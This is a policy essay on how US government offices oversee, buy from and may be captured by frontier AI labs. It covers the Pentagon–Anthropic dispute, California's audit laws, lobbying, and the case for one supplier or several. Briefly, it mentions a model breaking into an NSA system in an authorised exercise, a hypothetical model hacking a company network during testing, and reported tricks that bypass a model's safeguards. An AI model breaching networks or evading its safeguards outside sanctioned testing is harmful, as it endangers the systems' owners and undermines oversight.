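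OpenAI faced a milder version of the same problem when it delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive safety tests but objected to "the government picking the customers". An informal request is hard for a lab to refuse, and the lab can't be sure that the next government office that contacts it will feel bound by that request.

State law adds another possible conflict. Suppose a model breaks into a company's network during an intelligence agency's test. A state law may require the lab to report the incident within 15 days, while the agency insists that the incident is secret. Federal secrecy rules would normally prevail, but the lab's lawyers would have to decide whether they did in this case before any court ruled on it.

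### A coordinator without new powers

On 4 October President Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, which should in principle reduce the trouble that rival offices cause. In Dixit's example, four offices that agree on a joint reward can raise the strength of the incentive from 1/5 back to 1/2.

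The force has few means of enforcing an agreement. It will review the risks of AI and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the force's charter. It has 120 days to produce a report, so the deadline is around the start of February 2027. The force reports to the president and Wiles, and its recommendations could become orders only if they agree.

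Its leaders also bring their own offices' interests. They include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, which is investigating the labs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which are among the most eager customers for Mythos. Working in one group may help these officials catch contradictory orders before a lab receives them, but it may also help one of them recruit the others against a company. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

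Other departments have organised themselves to work with the force. The Justice Department's task force is to be the department's main contact with the force. According to The National Law Review, the task force will also keep the department's investigations from conflicting with one another, and can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI case or seek charges. It takes over the work of a group that the attorney general formed in January to challenge state AI laws in court. A lab that dislikes a state's rules may therefore have the support of the same department that could prosecute it.

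### Patrols and alarms

Congress has to supervise all these offices but cannot watch them all. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two kinds of oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). Under "police patrol" oversight, legislators regularly inspect a sample of what agencies do. Under "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens, companies and interest groups the means to complain, and act when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols take up time on conduct that bothers nobody, while a legislator who answers a complaint gets credit from the person who made it.

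Suppose agencies make 1,000 decisions about AI in a year, and ten are seriously wrong. A committee that inspects 100 at random will find one of the ten on average. If the people harmed complain about eight of the ten, and others make 20 unfounded complaints, the committee can find eight by inspecting only 28 decisions.

Relying on complaints loses its advantage when people do not know they have been harmed. If an agency used a model to search data it had bought about Americans, few of them would find out, and a committee that waited for complaints would miss most abuses. People with security clearances, such as the staff of the intelligence committees, therefore need to actively check secret uses of AI.

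People can also report risks for their own reasons. Commerce reportedly acted in June after Amazon and other companies warned that Anthropic's models were vulnerable to tricks that bypass their safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models, so its motives are hard to judge. Anthropic defended its safeguards but agreed to look for and address security risks in the models before Commerce lifted the controls. A complaint from a rival can be correct, but an office that acts only on complaints will hear more about some labs than others.

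Even direct briefings can be misunderstood. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood an authorised security exercise.

Congress can require officials to alert it when they use certain powers. The 2010 law on supply chain risks requires the defense secretary to notify committees and explain the basis for an exclusion. Pete Hegseth sent the letters, but they did not describe the milder measures he had considered. A court, not Congress, acted on the omission, after Anthropic sued. Congress may become more active, because Democrats won majorities there in November and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*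 (2026) predicts that they will investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. A lab that has worked hard to please one set of officials can later face questioning by others.

### Rival overseers as a protection

Having many overseers also protects the public, because one can notice what another misses. Suppose each of four offices has a 40 percent chance of detecting a lab's breach. If they work independently, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will detect it. The gain is much smaller if all four rely on the lab's own reports, since none of them can then detect a breach that the reports omit.

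The same multiplication works against a lab when every office can stop it. If four offices each have to approve a release, and each independently refuses one safe model in ten by mistake, together they will block about 34 percent of safe models. Adding overseers who can look and report is therefore safer than adding overseers who can forbid. Commerce's export order shows the danger of letting overseers forbid, since one department's decision took a tool away from another.

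Giving one office the sole power to forbid would prevent conflicting orders, but it would also remove a protection against that office's mistakes and grudges. In February 2026 the president, who can direct every other part of the executive branch, issued an order against Anthropic, and most agencies obeyed it within a week. A judge, whom he cannot direct, suspended it after 27 days.

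## Can AI companies capture the officials who oversee them?

Having several overseers protects the public only if the companies have not won them over. A regulator may be right to make a decision an industry likes, but critics often call it "captured" for doing so.

### What counts as capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), define capture as regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it should be able to show:

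- what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it
- that policy moved away from that and toward what the industry wanted
- that the industry sought the change and plausibly caused a good part of it

They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having.

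The June 2026 executive order, which shortened the government's planned period of early access to new models, meets part of this standard. If longer testing serves the public, the order favored the industry over the public, and it came soon after technology leaders reportedly called President Trump. But Trump's fear of falling behind China may explain the change by itself, and anyone who shares that fear would deny that longer testing serves the public.

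### Why officials might give way

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they want because they care about it more than anyone else does. Suppose a safety rule would cost a lab $300 million a year and be worth $2 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $680 million, more than twice what the lab would lose, but each person would have too little at stake to lobby for the rule. Stigler found that in the 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks and where trucks posed less of a competitive threat to railways.

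Stigler also thought that firms welcome rules that keep out competitors. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law on frontier AI, and Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that competitors might struggle to absorb the cost. But a lab that opposes a rule can also be accused of capture. If both support and opposition count as proof, a lab can't disprove the accusation by taking either position, so it matters whether the rule itself helps the public.

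*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, models a quieter kind of capture, in which a regulator learns something about a firm and can hide it from the legislature. In the earlier invented example, a ministry bought a model at a fixed price of $550 million, which gave an efficient lab $100 million more than it needed. An analyst who finds this out could save the ministry that money, so her silence is worth $100 million to the lab. Suppose the lab can reward her only indirectly, perhaps with a later job, and each dollar it spends is worth 10 cents to her. The lab can then offer her a reward she values at up to $10 million for staying silent. The ministry would have to pay her as much to report the truth, which no civil service would do.

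Laffont and Tirole also propose reducing what the firm gains from secrecy. If the lab bears only half its cost, its extra profit falls to $50 million and the most it can offer the analyst falls to $5 million, but the ministry gives up some cost savings. A government that doubts its own officials should therefore be warier of fixed prices than one that trusts them.

Officials can also adopt the industry's views without any reward. James Kwak calls this cultural capture in his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, have higher status, or know socially. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. He found that staff stationed inside banks deferred too much to those banks. One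 employee told him she had seen capture set in within three weeks.

Capture may have affected the nuclear inspectors who overlooked the damage at the Davis-Besse plant, and it could affect evaluators who work in Anthropic's or OpenAI's offices. It is hard to prove, because an official who agrees with a lab's engineers may have been persuaded by a good argument.

### What the companies spend

Companies must disclose what they spend lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $720,000 to slightly more than $3 million over the same period. Meta, which has much other business before Congress, spent about $26 million in 2025.

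Political spending does not always get the industry the policies it wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although many technology companies supported the ban. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had opposed it. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry some of what it had failed to get from Congress.

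Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a network of political committees founded in August 2025, wants light national rules to replace state rules. Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it says it raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that favors stronger safeguards. The two groups took opposite sides in the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law.

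This money may matter most through effects that nobody sees, such as a legislator in another state deciding not to introduce a bill after watching a committee spend millions against Bores. The split among donors makes it less likely that one company's view will prevail everywhere, but both networks depend on people with a stake in AI, and no group with a comparable budget represents people without one.

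### Moving between labs and government

Several people have moved between the labs and the offices that deal with them. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. In February 2026 Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board.

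Studies of other agencies disagree about how the prospect of a private-sector job affects officials' work. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private law firms had, on average, been tougher in enforcement. A tough record shows a future employer that a lawyer is skilled. A government tester might similarly impress a lab by finding a dangerous flaw in a model, but one who hopes to work for a particular lab may avoid upsetting it.

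Officials may also have a financial stake in the companies they deal with. Federal law bars them from working on matters that affect their own investments unless they receive a waiver. David Sacks received waivers in 2025 to advise Trump on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner at his venture capital firm. The White House said he had sold most of the holdings that raised a conflict. The New York Times counted 449 companies with ties to AI among the investments he kept, though many were software firms that merely advertise AI features. Sacks denied using the job to enrich himself.

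In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI for an advisory role at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted their advice on adopting technology and said it would keep them away from decisions affecting their companies. Three days later the Pentagon announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI. The two sides must have started negotiating well before the officers were commissioned, so the timing is weak evidence that their appointment affected the agreement. But an officer with no role in a contract can still influence what the Army buys by helping to shape its view of what it needs.

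### Two California laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires a company to undergo an audit. AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. These bodies may take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from carrying out audits that state law requires. This matters because SB 1119, which covers child safety at companies running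 companion chatbots, requires audits (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*).

Both bills changed a lot before they passed:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Law as signed | Whom the change favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813: lawsuits over certified models | Immunity for developers, later a presumption that they took reasonable care | An audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case | People harmed by AI |
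| SB 813: standards | A seven-member state commission writes them | The agency considers existing standards and consults working groups | Companies, probably |
| AB 1405: start of registration | 2027 | 2029 | Companies and auditors |
| AB 1405: jobs with an audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only during the audit | Companies and auditors |
| AB 1405: conflicts of interest | Rules on past and future jobs | A broad ban on interests likely to impair independence | The public |

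The immunity is in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), and the later presumption is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The drafts of the register law are in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

To apply Carpenter and Moss's standard, suppose that the public interest requires competent outsiders to check AI companies against standards that the companies did not write. SB 813 serves that interest better than its 2025 drafts did, because a certificate no longer protects a developer from lawsuits, but worse than the June 2026 draft did, because it drops the state commission. The changes to AB 1405 are also mixed. It now lets auditors negotiate for a job with a company as soon as they finish auditing it, which weakens the law where Laffont and Tirole would expect trouble. But it also forbids auditors to evaluate their own work, and people who have recently left a company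 cannot audit the work they did there.

Industry opposition may have contributed to the changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, records that the state Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The Chamber argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for hospitals, banks and every other user of AI. The committee's staff suggested making more use of existing agency staff or of working groups. By the end of August, lawmakers had removed the commission from the bill and kept the working groups. The Senate, which had approved an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, accepted this one by 37 to 0.

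The Chamber's objection therefore probably contributed to lawmakers' decision to drop the commission, but they had other reasons. They were already creating a separate commission on online safety, and in the June draft they tried to avoid having two. Both audit laws also ended up under the same agency. The Chamber's point about expertise was reasonable in any case.

The evidence against the frontier labs is weaker still. The July analysis lists neither OpenAI nor Anthropic as a supporter or opponent. OpenAI announced its support for both bills on the day Newsom signed them, after the legislature had finished with the text. That day, Chris Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* also called for mandatory national safety rules. The labs had also backed an Illinois bill that requires annual audits, and Anthropic's June proposal called for evaluators with no financial interest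 in the developer. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed even the final versions of both California laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The evidence on the two laws does not prove capture by the labs. At most, trade associations achieved weak capture of SB 813, since California still gains new rules for verifiers.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, is a better candidate. One version required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor any material reasonably needed, and send the results to the attorney general. The enacted law has no such requirement, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. In a letter to Newsom that August, quoted by PYMNTS, OpenAI asked California to treat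 developers as compliant if they signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter shows that OpenAI tried to reduce what the state could demand of it, but not that it got the audits removed. Trade associations argued that California had no qualified AI auditors, and that argument may have persuaded lawmakers on its merits. The laws of 2026 begin to answer it, so a later refusal to require audits would be harder to defend.

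### Writing the rules

The companies' best chance to shape SB 813 may come later, in its working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors have reason to expose each other's self-serving proposals, but they all gain from standards that are easy to meet. Few members of the public will follow their meetings about audit criteria.

Governments invite companies into this work because they lack the knowledge to do it alone. The FAA lets Boeing's engineers certify parts of Boeing's aircraft for the same reason. Federal technology chiefs learned about Anthropic's Mythos model from Anthropic. Congress has similar gaps in knowledge, and Anthropic has tried to fill one by drafting a federal AI safety bill and sending it to a few congressional offices. The press obtained the bill in October 2026. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous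 model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. It would also override some state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that officials had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He promised to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz objected that a company's opening text anchors the negotiation, so Anthropic should not have circulated a weak one.

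A lab's private drafts are better evidence of what it seeks than its essays. Sending a draft to Congress is ordinary lobbying, and going through a court protects companies from arbitrary orders. But Amodei had written in June that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards.

### When officials punish a lab

In 2026, Washington excluded Anthropic from defense work and ordered it to suspend its best models, which a government under the labs' control would have been unlikely to do. The labs also disagree with one another. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

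The evidence on Anthropic's exclusion fits favoritism toward loyal companies better than capture by them. Some facts do suggest that officials may have been serving Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump, in September 2025, and OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture itself by spreading fear about AI. But nobody has shown that a competitor asked for Anthropic's punishment. Sam Altman publicly opposed the supply chain designation, and the California court found that the government wanted to punish criticism.

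Politicians can also threaten an industry with costly measures and collect support from firms that want to be left alone, as the economist Fred McChesney described in 1987. Amazon, Google, Meta and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund. They might have been trying to buy influence or to avoid trouble, and donation records would look the same either way. Knowing whether the officials or the companies changed their positions afterwards would help distinguish the two. When labs accept "any lawful use" terms after seeing what happened to Anthropic, the state is influencing the companies.

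### What might help

Cooling-off periods are meant to keep officials from favoring companies they hope to work for later. Under US law, senior officials may not lobby their former agency for a year, but they can advise a company behind the scenes immediately. When Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic in 2025, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for the company until two years after leaving office.

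A total ban on lab jobs would discourage good candidates. If a tester could earn $190,000 in government and $900,000 at a lab, a one-year ban would cost her about $700,000. A ban covering only the company she had examined would cost her much less. AB 1405 originally had a similar rule for auditors, and California could restore it.

Governments also need experts of their own. Ordinary US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while Britain's AI Security Institute offers technical staff up to about £145,000. Congress lets some financial regulators pay above the usual scale and could do the same for AI testers. A hundred testers at $600,000 each would cost $60 million a year, or 7.5 percent of the combined $800 million ceiling on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies. Higher pay would not give testers access to a lab that refused them, and many of them would come from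 labs and share their former colleagues' outlook.

Rotating officials helps guard against capture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. In American banking, state and federal supervisors took turns examining the same banks, and Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that the federal supervisors were markedly stricter. That difference would have been hard to discover if one office had always done the work. Two teams of AI evaluators could take turns at a lab in the same way.

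Disclosure would make accusations of capture easier to test. Lobbying reports list the amounts spent and the bills or subjects involved, but not the wording a company asked for, so outsiders cannot tell who wanted SB 813's commission removed. Legislators could publish every amendment proposed by a company or trade association. Some bargaining would move to private calls, and companies would be more careful about what they put in writing. But disclosure could still influence what companies propose. Anthropic promised to revise its federal bill, which only a few congressional offices were meant to see, within days of the leak.

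## Should a state back one lab or buy from several?

An official who thinks a lab is asking too much can turn it down only if another company can do the work. Some governments accept dependence on a single domestic company, a "national champion", and try to control it closely. Others buy from several competing companies.

France comes closest to a champion policy in AI. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military and several public research bodies access to models from Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023. The models run on French infrastructure. They have generally scored below the best American ones, so the ministry gets a weaker product. But the US government cannot simply order Mistral to cut off foreigners, as its Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026.

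### What one lab could do better

Training a model is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so a state that pays for training gets more from one large run than from two half-size ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, which means doubling every five or six months. If a government splits a fixed budget equally between two labs, each gets half the computing power and falls about half a year behind where a single lab with all the money would be. The American government does not face this choice, because private investors already finance several labs.

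Each additional lab with a frontier model gives foreign spies another place to steal one. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 5 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one lab. If its attempts succeed or fail independently, it has a 19 percent chance of stealing from at least one of four. A single site is easier to guard, but a state that merely chooses one lab as its supplier leaves the other three as exposed as before. To reduce the risk, it would have to close them or keep them from building comparable models.

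Responsibility for a failure is clearer when a state has one supplier. Palantir runs the Pentagon's Maven system, where officials feed satellite and drone imagery into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. If such a system identifies the wrong building as a target, Palantir can blame a model, and the model's maker can blame the data. Buying several models lets a ministry compare their answers, but agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) found that, in one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

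The remaining argument for a champion is about safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger, and so can letting them know each other's progress, as a ministry does when it publishes comparisons. But backing a champion ends the race at home only if the state also stops other companies from competing for business customers, and it doesn't end the race with labs abroad.

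The US government once had similar reasons to keep all nuclear weapons design at Los Alamos. Instead it opened Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor, and the two laboratories still review each other's warheads. The government owned both, so it could have competition without depending on private firms.

### One cloud contract, then four

The Pentagon has tried relying on a single supplier for cloud computing. Officials planning the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, argued that one provider would be easier to secure and that using several would require a competition for every order. In 2019 they chose Microsoft for a contract worth up to $10 billion.

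Amazon challenged the JEDI cloud contract award, claiming that President Trump had interfered. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, about two months after a court refused to dismiss Amazon's protest. In its announcement, published in Intelligence Community News' *DoD cancels JEDI Cloud contract*, the department cited changes in its needs and in the industry, not the lawsuit. The lawsuit could still have contributed, since the delay gave the department's needs and the industry time to change.

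A single award gives the loser a strong reason to sue. Suppose a rival expects $1 billion in profit from the work and has a 20 percent chance of overturning the award. The lawsuit is then worth up to $200 million to it, far more than the legal fees. A company that already has a place on a shared contract has less to gain from suing.

In December 2022, Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon won places on JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) (Copp and O'Brien, 2022), more than three years after Microsoft won JEDI. JWCC consists of four separate contracts that run until 2028 and share a $9 billion ceiling, according to ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract*.

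When the Pentagon cancelled its JEDI cloud contract, its research indicated that only Microsoft and Amazon could meet its requirements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI, Looks to New Cloud Contract*. Seventeen months later it signed with four companies. A ten-year commitment to one company locks in the buyer's current judgment of the others, which may soon be wrong in a fast-moving industry.

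Companies on JWCC are not guaranteed work and have to win individual orders. The Navy has given orders to all four, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. MeriTalk reported that an official at the agency that manages the contract said orders were growing but did not give numbers for each armed service. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the four compete on price. Moving software from one company's cloud to another is expensive, so competition for an order may still leave an office with a single supplier for that system.

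### When a second supplier pays for itself

Buying a weapon from a second maker can cost more than it saves, because a factory's cost per weapon falls with practice. Suppose each doubling of a factory's output cuts the average cost of a missile by 10 percent. If one firm can build 2,000 missiles for an average of $900,000 each, two firms building 1,000 each will spend an average of $1 million. Competition then has to cut prices by 10 percent to make up the difference, and by more to cover a second set of tools.

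How much rivals cut prices depends on how badly they want the work. Greer and Liao (1986), who studied missile programs, found that competition between two makers tended to save money when the aerospace industry had spare capacity and to raise costs when it was busy. Labs without enough chips to serve all their business customers are in a similar position to a busy industry, and have little reason to offer a ministry a discount.

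Dividing an order can also weaken competition. Anton and Yao (1992), in *Coordination in Split Award Auctions*, analyze a buyer that will either give one firm the whole order or divide it between two. Each firm can block the split by asking a very high price for its share, so a split happens only if both firms' bids allow it. The firms can therefore coordinate their prices without communicating. A ministry that wants low prices should avoid promising each lab a fixed share.

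The record on jet engines is mixed. In 1984 the Air Force began dividing its orders for F-16 engines between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric. GAO later cited Air Force figures showing that the first four years of competition saved about 21 percent of the engines' lifetime cost. For the F-35, GAO estimated in 2007 that a second engine would pay for itself if competition saved 10 to 12 percent. The Pentagon doubted that competition would save that much and cancelled the second engine in 2011, leaving the aircraft with one engine maker.

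A second AI lab has already trained its model, so a ministry that adds one pays mainly to test the model, clear it for secret networks and connect it to the ministry's data. Let K be the yearly cost of this, p the chance of losing the first lab in a given year, and D the damage the loss would do. Leaving aside any effect on prices, the second lab is worth having if

p × D > K

Suppose a ministry that loses its only model wastes $2 million a day for the 200 days it needs to install another. The total loss, D, is then $400 million. If p, the chance of losing the model in a given year, is 10 percent, a spare is worth up to $40 million a year, so the ministry should pay $25 million a year for one but not $60 million.

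If the second lab also has a 10 percent chance of dropping out, independently of the first, its value falls to $36 million. A third lab helps only in the 1 percent of years when both others are gone, so it is worth less than $4 million as insurance. In wartime D could be many times larger, which might justify a third or fourth lab. Otherwise a ministry needs other reasons to keep that many, such as bargaining power or the labs' different strengths.

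The formula treats p as a matter of luck, but the Pentagon lost Anthropic through its own decision. A ministry with a good backup supplier has less to fear from a quarrel with its main one, so paying for a backup may make losing the main supplier more likely.

### Four contracts and one usable model

The Pentagon has signed agreements with a growing list of AI companies:

| Date | What the Pentagon set up | Companies |
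|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Prototype agreements, each worth up to $200 million | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil, a platform for sensitive but unclassified work | Google; OpenAI and xAI from 31 August 2026 |
| May 2026 | Agreements for classified networks, announced without a value | SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle |

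When the Pentagon's AI office announced the 2025 awards, it said they would give the military the technology and talent of leading American labs (CDAO, 2025). Yet in early 2026 the Pentagon had contracts with four suppliers but only Claude for its most secret work. Under Secretary Emil Michael called this a mistake and said it would have been one even without the dispute, since any lab can fall behind the others (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

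Adding models took longer than officials had expected, even on the unclassified platform. When GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later and that the dispute with Anthropic derailed the plan to add Claude.

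Replacing Claude was a harder test. In a memo on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products, according to records from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving the operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, Michael said the work was about 90 percent complete. On 5 October, 214 days after the memo, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

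Michael said the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use a week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran. Several described it as embedded in Maven. Michael had reason to make the move sound smooth, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. Both accounts could be right if Maven's main functions had moved but some analysts were still using Claude elsewhere.

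Seven months is fast for defense contracting but slow for a military at war. Michael says that Maven's users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok faster, though he led the Pentagon's side of the dispute. The episode suggests that the department should keep at least two models in daily use on its classified networks, because a backup contract is of little use if the lab's model isn't installed.

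Keeping models easy to swap limits their usefulness, because the connections to other software that make a model more useful also make it harder to remove. One official told DefenseScoop that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, because it could not reach an email inbox and other software could not call its models directly.

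Having several suppliers also helps only if the buyer knows which is best for each job. In a July letter to Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how the Pentagon decides this and what tests it uses to compare models. She pointed out that the department's May announcement cited only the amount of use as evidence of success (Warren 2026).

### How rivals weaken a refusal

Suppose each of four labs has a 50 percent chance of refusing a certain contract term. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, so the government can find a lab that accepts about 94 percent of the time. If the labs follow one another, the chance that all four refuse can be as high as 50 percent, and so can the chance that all four accept. If there is a 50 percent chance that they move together and they otherwise decide independently, all four refuse about 28 percent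 of the time.

A government with several independent suppliers is therefore unlikely to face a veto from any of them, which addresses much of the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. But having several suppliers also discourages each lab from setting limits. A sole supplier can prevent a use by refusing. A lab with three independent rivals prevents it only if they all refuse too, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. If prevention is all it cares about, a lab willing to give up $800 million to prevent the use should now give up only $100 million. Each lab that reasons this way becomes more likely to accept, so the chance that all four refuse is probably below 6 percent.

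Some companies object to taking part regardless of what their rivals do. Anthropic argued that dropping its two limits would erode the purpose for which it was founded. The press reported xAI's deal for classified work a day before Hegseth's ultimatum in February, and Warren's letter cites a report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic kept its limits, but they no longer applied to most of the AI the Pentagon was using.

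Labs could protect a limit by adopting it together. In February hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's terms, but both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway. A formal pact among competitors to refuse a customer's terms could also break US antitrust law, though each lab may lawfully refuse on its own. Competition between labs therefore lets a government escape reasonable limits as well as unreasonable ones.

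### The same chips and the same clouds

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes all eight companies on its May list as leading frontier AI companies, but they do different jobs. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX train frontier models. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle mainly rent out computing power, although some of them train models too. Reflection, which Breaking Defense noted is backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released a model by July, according to Warren. So in practice the eight agreements gave the Pentagon about three well-established frontier models.

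Those models depend on some of the same suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to most labs, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. If each of four labs independently has a 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a year, the chance of losing all four is 1 in 10,000. Adding a 3 percent chance that something they all rely on fails raises that chance to just over 3 percent, and a fifth or a tenth lab would barely reduce it.

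If TSMC stopped delivering chips, models already installed on government computers would keep running, but every lab's next model would be late. If a cloud company failed or withdrew, every model on its machines would stop immediately. A ministry that already buys from two labs on the same cloud therefore gains more by moving one lab's models to another cloud, or onto its own servers, than by adding a third lab on that cloud.

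Backing a national champion does not remove the dependence either. Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips, so the US government could delay Mistral's next model by restricting chip exports, though it could not switch off the models already running on French machines.

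## Can the state or the lab force the other to give way?

A government that cannot persuade a lab may try to force it, and a lab may try to hold out. How well either does depends mostly on what each would have without an agreement. Economists often use a rule based on John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, in which each side gets the value of its alternative plus half of the value the deal adds.

### Dividing what a deal is worth

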